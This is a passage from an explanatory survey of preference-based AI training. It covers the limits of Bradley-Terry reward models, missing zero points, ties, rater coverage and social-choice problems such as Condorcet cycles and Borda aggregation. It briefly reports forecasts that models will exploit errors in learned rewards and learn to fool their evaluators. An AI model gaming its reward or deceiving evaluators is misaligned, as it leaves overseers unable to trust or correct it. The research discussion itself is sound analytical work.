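Comparing the method to a person pressing a button describes the mechanism fairly, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds. The argument from recognition holds that a specification is unnecessary, so critics need to do more than ask for one. They need to show that the person will press the button at the wrong times, or that the learned score will fail in cases the person never judged. Defenders have shown that learned rewards can keep working for longer than one crude formula, but not that they will keep working long enough for a much more capable system.

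The *Compendium* also reports the view that most of the practical difficulty is in getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale. Stiennon and colleagues tried to do this with their instructions and chat room. But the more fully researchers' instructions define good behaviour, the less the result depends on raters recognising it for themselves.

Some participants agreed more than the slogans suggest. *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022) separated several versions of the question. A commenter called davidad thought it relatively uncontroversial that the method is not sufficient on its own and that it is plausibly useful as part of something larger. Davidad objected that human feedback is systematically wrong, because raters approve of impressive-looking made-up answers much more than of "I don't know". Buck agreed with that point.

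### What the defenders concede

OpenAI's 2017 post concedes that the results are "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about which behaviour looks right. An evaluator who understands the task poorly may give less helpful feedback, and a behaviour can look correct without being correct. The argument that recognition is enough therefore applies only where evaluators can recognise good behaviour from what they see.

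Leike and colleagues set aside whose preferences a system should learn and how to combine the preferences of different people. They say that systems exploiting errors in the learned reward may be the greatest weakness of their approach, and stress that its success is not guaranteed. In a later essay, Leike accepts that raters' preferences did not capture some problems with InstructGPT and ChatGPT, such as unsafe responses, and predicts that models will eventually learn to fool their evaluators.

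Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But they wrote that where people disagree about the correct behaviour, researchers' own labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and members of the affected groups should help to define good behaviour. Lambert concedes that even when raters agree, the answer they choose is often not correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

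## The view that comparisons give a ranking and not a standard

Because raters must sometimes choose between two wrong answers, some researchers conclude that comparisons can rank behaviours but cannot supply a standard for judging them. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that researchers often treat the chosen response as desirable, although raters judged only that it was better than the alternative.

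This objection applies even to a careful rater whose tastes never change and who answers as many comparisons as anyone asks for. Her choices still don't show how good a response must be to be acceptable. Depending on how she chooses, they may also not show how much better one response is than another.

### The missing zero point

Suppose she prefers response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning, A's score must be 1 higher than B's, and B's must be 2 higher than C's. Many sets of scores satisfy this:

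| A | B | C | If zero is the lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | All three are acceptable, C only just |
| 103 | 102 | 100 | All three are acceptable by a wide margin |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | None is acceptable |

The predicted rate at which A beats C is also 95% in every row, so more comparisons of these responses cannot distinguish between the rows. The general reason, given in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), is that adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant.

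The last row could easily be the true one. Suppose all three responses are instructions to clean a bath by mixing bleach with an acid. A includes advice to open a window, B has no advice about ventilation, and C includes advice to shut the door. A careful rater would rank them A, B, C, although all three would be dangerous.

The constant makes no difference when a policy only has to choose among responses to one prompt. Under the drift penalty, the best policy weights each response by exp(r/β). Adding 100 to every score multiplies every weight by exp(100/β), and this common factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. Training on the scores in any of the table's three rows therefore gives the same policy.

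### When the zero matters

A system that can decline to answer needs more than a ranking of its answers. If a developer gives refusal a score of 0, a system using the first row should answer with A and one using the last row should refuse, even though both rows fit the same comparisons.

Rho and Lee study this problem in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. On a hard prompt, that response may be only the least bad. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. With a perfectly accurate score, the number would have fallen, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an acceptable response. Errors in the learned score must therefore have contributed, along with the lack of a zero point separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

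The zero also matters when a developer compares answers to different prompts. Suppose a company can have a pharmacist check only one answer in a thousand and wants to send the worst ones. An answer that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily worse than an answer that scores 5 on another, because the prompts may have different constants added to their scores. The reward model scores both answers, but it wasn't trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts. The constants do cancel if the set of prompts is fixed and the developer only wants the policy with the highest total score, because every policy receives the same constant on each prompt. The choice between policies then depends on the size of the gaps between scores on the same prompt.

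A further problem is that adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change the best policy when an agent can end its own task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If the goal is five steps away, the direct route scores −5 and a wandering route of 20 steps scores −20, so the agent should go straight there. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the direct route score 5 and the wandering route score 20, so the best policy is never to arrive.

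Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish the two rewards, because every two-step clip gains the same 4 points and the predicted choices don't change. Knox and colleagues found that learning performed catastrophically in tasks of this kind unless they corrected for the problem, with both simulated and human choices. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers commonly make every attempt last the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 to avoid giving away the goal, and it would also have protected them from an arbitrary constant.

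### How much better

Suppose the rater always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If A scores 1 and C scores 0, her choices are consistent with any score for B between 0 and 1.

An agent has to choose between an action that certainly produces B and one with an even chance of producing A or C. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average. If B's score is 0.9, the agent should take B, and if B's score is 0.1, it should gamble. The rater makes the same choices among A, B and C in both cases. Those choices show only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information), but the agent also needs the size of the gaps between them (cardinal information).

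Knox and colleagues prove the point with a similar case. A safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, for an average of 0.5, but not if it is 9, for an average of −0.5. A rater who compares outcomes gives the same ranking in both versions, with winning first, safety second and losing last. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, describe a practical form of the problem, in which an AI system must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre.

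One remedy is to ask the rater about the gambles. If she is indifferent between B for certain and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of C, then B lies nine-tenths of the way from C to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of utility on choices of this kind in the 1940s. These answers fix the relative sizes of the gaps even if the rater never makes mistakes. They still don't fix the zero point, because 1 and 0 were arbitrary labels for A and C.

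The size of the difference between two answers matters even when no outcome is uncertain. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two hypothetical language models that answer the same three prompts. One corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 points. The other has better spelling and style on the remaining two prompts, worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far better overall.

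From such cases they prove that no training method restricted to ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model. The theorem concerns a single coherent preference, which they take to be the developer's, so it does not depend on disagreement between raters. It is a worst-case result, because a method must succeed for every possible preference and set of models. If one model were better on all three prompts, a ranking would be enough to select it.

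Training makes trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. The training made these trade-offs without direct information about which were worthwhile, though the result doesn't show that they were bad.

### Reading strength from hesitation

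Developers normally get the size of the gaps from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a rater's inconsistency as evidence. If A beats B with probability p, then

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 99% gives a gap of 4.6, and 99.9% gives 6.9. At 100% the formula divides by zero, so no finite gap fits, and a larger gap always predicts the rater's choices slightly better than a smaller one.

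Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and co-workers pointed out in 2023 that this makes the drift penalty ineffective. The best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(gap/β), which grows without limit as the gap does, for any β. At the optimum, the losing response therefore has a probability of zero, even if the rater thought it only slightly worse and the developer set a heavy penalty.

Unanimity is also normal in real datasets because, as Whitfill and Slocum note, they typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, and a single choice is always unanimous. Training can always reduce the loss on that choice by widening the gap, for example from about 0.007 at a gap of 5 to about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training at some point and the network must also fit other, similar comparisons. Its size therefore reflects those constraints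 as well as the rater's view.

A win rate, even an exact one, measures how easy a choice was, which can be very different from how much the choice mattered. Whitfill and Slocum compare two changes that nearly everyone would approve. One corrects an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win close to 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally large improvements.

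The gap also depends on how raters are assumed to make mistakes. If A wins 90% of the time, the plain formula gives a gap of 2.2. With Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers, the same win rate gives a gap of 2.8. We cannot tell from the comparisons which number is right without knowing why the rater chose B the other 10% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five people supplied more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. One of the highest values, 6.34, was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. A low value, 0.13, was for the better of two accurate answers about the nuclear family. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This is encouraging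 but unsurprising, because the first model was tested on the same kind of label it had learned from. The payments were also hypothetical. And the amounts measure only how much better one response is than another, so the scale still has no zero point.

Kaufmann and colleagues instead infer how strong a preference is from how quickly the rater answers, because quick answers often indicate strong preferences. With simulated response times, their method needed 61 to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Response times also vary between people and with the difficulty of the text, so the method compares times only within similar groups, such as one rater's answers.

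### What comparisons determine in theory

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of comparison can reveal about a reward function. They assume a finite world whose rules the learner knows, a rater who judges behaviour by its total reward, and unlimited answers about every pair. Future rewards count for less than immediate ones, at a rate the learner also knows. Their results depend on what the rater compares and on whether her mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry pattern:

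| What the rater compares | Her mistakes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, including an empty clip | Bradley-Terry | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Complete runs from the start | Bradley-Terry | A constant in every run's total, the division of the total between steps, and the rewards for events no run can reach |
| Clips of any length, including an empty clip | None | The unit of measurement and the rewards for impossible events, and in some worlds everything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are above or below zero |
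| Complete runs from the start | None | At least the constant, the division between steps, the unit and the rewards for unreachable events |
| Gambles between complete runs | None | The constant, the division between steps, the unit and the rewards for unreachable events |

A rater who makes mistakes can thus reveal more than one who makes none. With unlimited data, the learner can see exactly how often she prefers one clip to the other, and the Bradley-Terry model converts that frequency into a difference in reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the precise form of the mistakes, and they doubt that real data follow such assumptions perfectly.

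The first row of the table recovers a zero because an empty clip has a total reward of 0. If a rater prefers a single step to an empty clip, the step's reward is positive. The agent in the earlier example could then learn whether an extra step raises or lowers its total reward. This comparison is hard to make, though, because nobody knows how a person should compare a second of robot movement with nothing. It also identifies events worth having, which may not be the same as acceptable behaviour.

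### Raters who judge decisions

All these results assume that the rater adds up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues think people often judge differently. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads towards the wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the second, it starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

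Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge by regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best action available at that moment. If the driver in the second clip did as well as anyone could, the clip has a regret of zero. The driver in the first clip should have braked or turned, so that clip has positive regret. In the gamble with a prize of 11, a rater who judges by regret prefers the risky action even when it loses, because taking the risk was the right decision.

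They prove that choices based on regret identify the complete set of optimal policies if the data include every pair of clips of a given length infinitely often. This holds even if the rater never makes mistakes. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions all have zero regret and tie for first place, so the learner can read the optimal action in each situation from the top of the ranking. Choices based on total reward can fail to identify the set when the rater never makes mistakes, when tasks can end early, or when each clip contains only one step.

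Comparisons of one-step clips contain no information about the discount factor, which determines how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. Developers of language models usually treat a response as one step. That does no harm if the exchange ends there, but if it continues, a rater who judges each reply separately doesn't show whether a tutor should give the answer now or ask a question that helps the student more later.

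Knox and colleagues also collected choices from people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about a simulated delivery vehicle, which gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did and led to policies that more closely matched people's interests. The setting was a simple grid, where a person can usually work out the best route.

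Regret is the best answer so far to the problem of the missing constant, because it has a natural zero. But zero regret means that no better action was available. If every response a model can give about mixing cleaning products is dangerous, the least dangerous one has zero regret. The theorem also requires that the rater can already recognise optimal behaviour, and her comparisons pass that knowledge on. Knox and colleagues accept that she is less likely to recognise it where she has little expertise.

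### When Bradley-Terry is false

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if no set of scores produces the rater's actual win rates, training still finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The closest approximation is the one with the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

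The scores from training can suggest strengths of preference that the comparisons don't show. Suppose our rater always knows that A is better than B and B is better than C, but presses the wrong button 27% of the time, however large the difference is. A then beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time, so the win rates contain no information about the size of the differences. Training nonetheless scores A about 0.68 above B and B about 0.68 above C, which predicts win rates of 66% for A against B and for B against C, and 80% for A against C. If the dataset contains ten times as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, the gaps become about 0.95 and 0.57. The order is still right, but the apparent strength of the rater's preferences depends on how often the developer asked about each pair.

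In a test with 16 artificial items, Pukdee and colleagues altered the win rates so that no set of scores could reproduce them, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, training recovered nearly the same scores from the altered data as from the original. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data and 2.8 on the original. More data brought the scores closer to their target but couldn't remove the error from using the wrong model.

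They also let developers anticipate the problem. The Bradley-Terry model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, winning and losing responses are produced independently. A dataset in which someone makes each winner by editing the loser strongly violates this condition.

### Ties

A rater who thinks two responses are equally good must sometimes choose one. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show that these forced choices shrink the measured gaps between scores. They use a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that adds a number, θ, to control how readily a rater declares a tie. When two scores are equal, the chance of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so θ = 3 gives 50%.

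If the rater has to break ties and does so at random, some of her choices express no preference. With θ at 3, a true gap of 1 is then estimated as 0.77, and a true gap of 3 as 2.54. Small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so multiplying every score by the same number cannot correct them. Liu and colleagues derive a correction, but it requires the extended model to be right and raters to break ties at random. Their experiments used language models to label ties because few datasets include ties labelled by humans.

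Keeping the ties would give a better measure of strength, but a tie between two excellent answers looks the same as a tie between two dangerous ones. Developers also often throw ties away. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes 3,600 comparisons of answers to legal questions, of which only 1,220 had a winner and the rest were discarded as ties. Rho and Lee report a more direct loss of information in the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. Raters could mark that neither response was valid, which is a judgement about acceptability, but the developers used the mark only to remove those examples.

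### Behaviours no rater saw

Even unlimited data about some responses may not determine how others compare. If a rater compares A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, her choices don't determine how the first pair scores relative to the second. A neural network will estimate this from similarities between the responses, so the answer depends on the network as well as the rater.

Random pairs can hide this problem. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, consider a rater who never makes mistakes and scores each option by a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, and the more accurate answer in every pair is also the warmer one. Any positive weights then predict all the rater's choices, including those between new pairs of the same kind. Different weights can only give different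 predictions when one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer.

Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently predict a faultless rater's choices on new pairs from the same source, but for many sources cannot efficiently recover the weights behind those choices. If the learner can choose which pairs to ask about, it can recover the weights, even when the rater sometimes makes mistakes. Good predictions on a test set are therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what the rater cares about, unless the test includes pairs that distinguish between possible explanations of the rater's choices.

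Common ways of collecting data leave gaps of this kind. A developer may generate N responses, take the best as the winner and use either the worst or a random one as the loser. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) disputes the common intuition that a larger N improves such data, because the learned reward also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. When N is large and the loser is always the worst response, middling responses hardly ever appear.

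Pukdee and colleagues measured how well four public datasets covered the comparisons in a test of general instructions. Reward models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety agreed with the test labels 74% and 75% of the time. Models trained on a dataset with much better coverage reached 78%, and those trained on the test's own kind of data reached 82%. Coverage doesn't fully explain these results, since the 78% dataset had the best coverage of the four but not the highest agreement. The evidence that coverage matters is only suggestive, because the study used just four datasets and its test labels came from another reward model.

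### Whether a good policy needs more

Supporters of preference-based training can reply that it aims to produce a good policy, which may not need the missing information. Skalse and colleagues' results give this reply considerable support. For most of the kinds of data they study, every reward function that fits the data has the same optimal policies as the true one in the training environment, so the missing constant and unit do no harm there. Kaufmann and colleagues add that when each action's outcome is certain, the optimal policy depends only on how the outcomes are ranked.

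The reply works well for a model that must pick one of several responses to a prompt and can always produce the best one. It is weaker for training in practice, which may never reach the optimum. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may then need to rank all policies correctly, because two reward functions can share a best policy and disagree about the second best. A language model that must stay close to its starting point faces this problem whenever it can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another.

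The same theorems have two exceptions. A ranking without distances is not enough if actions have uncertain outcomes, as the gambles showed. The reassurance also applies only to the setting in which the learner was trained. If a new setting makes a previously impossible event possible, the old comparisons do not limit the reward for that event.

A further reply is that comparisons can supply a zero point if one of the options is to give no answer. Rho and Lee let raters reject every response and set the score of rejection at 0. A response's score is then the natural log of the ratio between how often raters choose it and how often they reject everything. If raters can only accept or reject one response, a 73% acceptance rate gives it a score of 1, and a 27% rate gives it a score of −1. In a test on film reviews, a system that withheld responses with low scores returned 70% fewer unacceptable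 ones than ordinary best-of-N sampling.

This shows that comparisons can establish a zero. The choice of options to compare matters more than the use of comparisons, and separate labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" could also establish a zero. But a response that is better than silence may still be bad. Someone whose child has swallowed bleach may be better off with a vague answer than with none, but a poison specialist would still call the vague answer unacceptable. Rho and Lee allow the threshold to vary from prompt to prompt, because people tolerate more errors in a creative task than in a factual one.

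The rater also needs some basis for deciding when to reject everything. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* uses a rule set in advance that declining to answer beats any attempt, however well written, if the documents supplied with the question don't contain the answer.

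## The view that raters share no single ranking

A careful rater has a ranking to report, but developers combine the answers of dozens or hundreds of people, who may not share one. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's rankings into one decision. Some researchers who apply it to preference-based training argue that fitting a single reward model amounts to holding an election whose rules nobody chose. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and point out that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

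### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B and C as follows:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, known as a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce the loop, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through these win rates under the Bradley-Terry model. A win rate of two-thirds requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Three such gaps around the loop would require A to score 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses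 the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so training on its scores favours none of them.

A more detailed reward model can make this worse. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from disagreements that no score can fit. Extra detail reduces the first kind of error but can expose more cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

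How often cycles occur depends on how opinions vary. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kaizhao Liu and co-workers that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast, and they attribute this to adding raters. The number of responses must matter too. If raters are equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three responses, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three raters and only about 9% with millions. But a language model can give thousands of different responses to a prompt, and if opinions are random, at least one set of three will almost certainly form a cycle.

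Real opinions aren't random. If raters differ only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved this in the 1940s for preferences of this kind along any single scale.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Majorities can also mislead when there are only two options. Suppose six raters think A is slightly better than B, by 1 unit each, and four think B is much better than A, by 5 units each. Choosing A benefits the six by 6 units in total, while choosing B benefits the four by 20. If every rater picks the option they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher and training favours it.

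Information about strength of preference was already missing with a single rater, but here its absence determines whose interests prevail. The totals assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone, which economists have long disputed. Someone who rejects such totals can't say that B is better for the group, but they would need a reason other than total benefit to prefer A, such as majority rule.

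*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case, in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American colleges, using feedback from customers who mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

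Raters' mistakes can make the minority's preferred option win most comparisons. If the raters in the first example follow the Bradley-Terry model, each of the six who prefer A chooses it only 73% of the time, because the difference seems small to them, while each of the four who prefer B chooses it more than 99% of the time. B then wins about 56% of all comparisons. If the raters were twice as sensitive to differences, A would win about 53%. The result depends on how decisively people choose, which a developer can't learn from one answer per person.

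### What training does with hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's income or the instructions they were following. They prove that when raters differ in hidden context, standard training combines their preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by the average rate at which it beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

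Training adjusts each response's score until the predicted average win rate matches the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores follow the same order as the Borda counts. Without the drift penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest count, the Borda winner. With the penalty, as Halpern and colleagues explain, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that increases with its Borda count.

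The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. If C is a clumsy paraphrase of B, B wins only because the dataset includes that paraphrase. Without C, the reward model would favour A. Halpern and colleagues think such near-duplicates are especially likely with language models, which produce many wordings of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and co-workers have proposed giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, which works only if the developer can measure resemblance well.

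The three raters could also make A win by falsely ranking the responses A, C, B, which would lower B's count to 40%. If the developer instead collected several answers for each pair and kept only the majority's choice, A would win with honest raters. Halpern and colleagues say that many developers do this, which turns the method into the Copeland rule, where the response that wins the most pairwise majority votes comes first.

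Averaging over hidden differences is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their average benefit if individual tastes scatter around that average in the same way for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone without seeing the hidden context. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences than an average would. That hurts the students who need Pell Grants, but the researchers note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

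The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset from Anthropic, an AI company. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model received no information about which question they had answered. The researchers gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both.

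Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. A wide range is a sign that raters were judging by different standards. When they ranked responses by the bottom of the range, harmful responses won only 13% of the time in the better of two versions, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method found a conflict that nobody had labelled, though the conflict came from the raters' instructions, not their values.

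### Rules that an election should obey

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a fair rule should arguably have. In the mid-twentieth century, Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking must sometimes override a unanimous preference or let other options affect how it ranks a pair, unless one person dictates the result. The Borda count fails in the second way, as when adding the paraphrase C reversed the order of A and B.

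Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test preference-based training against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking.

When responses can be given any score, standard training satisfies Pareto optimality but not majority consistency. In the five-rater example, most raters prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, but the scores rank B first, then A, then C.

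Real reward models can't score each response independently, because they calculate every score from the same learned features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study the simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that standard training can then violate both axioms, even if every rater ranks every response.

In a simplified example, a reward model can contradict a preference that every rater shares. Suppose 60% of raters like jokes and dislike footnotes, but like a joke slightly more than they dislike a footnote. For the other 40%, jokes and footnotes are swapped. Everyone then prefers an answer with one joke and one footnote to a plain answer. In the training data, 60% prefer two jokes to none, so the model gives each joke a weight of about 0.2, and 60% prefer no footnote to one, so it gives a footnote a weight of about −0.4. It therefore scores the answer with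 one of each at about −0.2 and the plain answer at 0, ranking the plain answer higher. It still does so if the data include one direct comparison of these two answers for every hundred comparisons of each other kind.

The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues accept that complete unanimity is rare, but argue that a method should not ignore the strongest agreement a group can express. They report that a 2026 paper by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to more flexible reward models. Ge, Halpern and colleagues designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both axioms.

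### How much users can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity called distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could provide to the average benefit users actually get. A distortion of 2 means that users might get as little as half the average benefit that was possible.

They suppose that each user gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between the two values is multiplied by η, a number that controls how consistently users choose the response they value more. If η is 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time.

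If the probability of choosing A rose in a straight line with the difference in value, the average win rate would reveal the average difference, and nothing would be lost. But the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so strong preferences affect the win rate less than their size warrants. Gölz and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines to limit the resulting error. They show that if each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

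(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many responses to choose from. This is the slope of the curve at zero divided by its average slope between differences of 0 and 1. It comes to 2.5 when η is 5, and roughly η/2 when η is large.

The proof relies on a population whose comparisons don't show which response is best on average. Suppose η is 5 and a fifth of users value A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every response then wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons with any other. A's average value is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08, so A is 2.5 times as good, but a method that gets one answer per user can't identify A as the better response.

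The guarantees differ between training methods. For η = 5:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| RLHF | More than 2.5, at most 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The exponential result comes from a case in which raters mostly compare A or B with a popular response C, and rarely with each other. The reward model fits the comparisons with C at the expense of those between A and B, and ranks A and B the wrong way round. If the starting model almost never produces C, the limit on drift forces the policy to choose between A and B. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the compared responses come from the starting model. Since developers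 try to compare responses from the model in training or a closely related one, the exponential result may have little bearing on current practice.

Rémi Munos and co-workers developed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies instead of scoring responses. Each policy is trained to produce the response that raters are more likely to prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For Ann, Ben and Cat, that policy gives each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that response, so in the five-rater example it gives A.

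The Nash policy has the better bound because it at least draws with every permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average benefit. Gölz and colleagues can therefore compare those two policies directly, and the curve loosens the bound only once. The Borda winner is guaranteed only a good average record against all responses, so the curve loosens the bound twice when they compare it with the best policy.

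Nash learning limits the loss but doesn't recover how strongly raters feel. If the six raters who mildly prefer A never make mistakes, it still chooses A over B. Its way of handling cycles also suits some questions better than others. Varying a joke from one user to the next seems reasonable, but few people would want a system to refuse a dangerous request only a third of the time.

The guarantees also become weaker as raters become more reliable. When raters never make mistakes, the classical bounds grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) shows that the bound can depend on the number of features instead, if everyone's values are weighted sums of the same features.

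### Disagreement or error

How far these arguments apply depends on how much raters disagree. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, the same rate as the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries. Yuntao Bai and co-workers, who collected Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses in 2022, reported only about 63% agreement between their researchers and their raters.

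These figures don't distinguish disagreement from error. If every rater shared the same ranking but pressed the wrong button 16% of the time, two raters would agree on 73% of pairs. They would also agree on 73% if nobody made mistakes but 16% of them sincerely held the opposite view on each pair. Asking people the same question twice helps separate disagreement from error. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that much of the disagreement in such datasets comes from individual raters answering inconsistently, although that study used different people and different answers.

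Defenders of standard training can reply that it is often appropriate. On questions of fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, combining many answers should reduce the effect of raters' mistakes. Ge, Halpern and colleagues accept that estimating a shared truth from noisy answers is a well-established approach, but they object to using it where people have different values.

Direct evidence shows that people want different things from AI systems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries describing in their own words how a language model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Those who wanted truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some asked for sources, some for expert opinion and some for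 unpopular views.

These percentages overstate the conflict, because the answers averaged 40 words and people who don't mention a value may still want it. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Classifying the answers was partly subjective, and two people who did so independently had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clearest evidence of conflict is that some people asked for safety restrictions and for models that seem human, while others rejected these. Many people also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which raters can't express by choosing between two responses.

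### Separate answers and better rules

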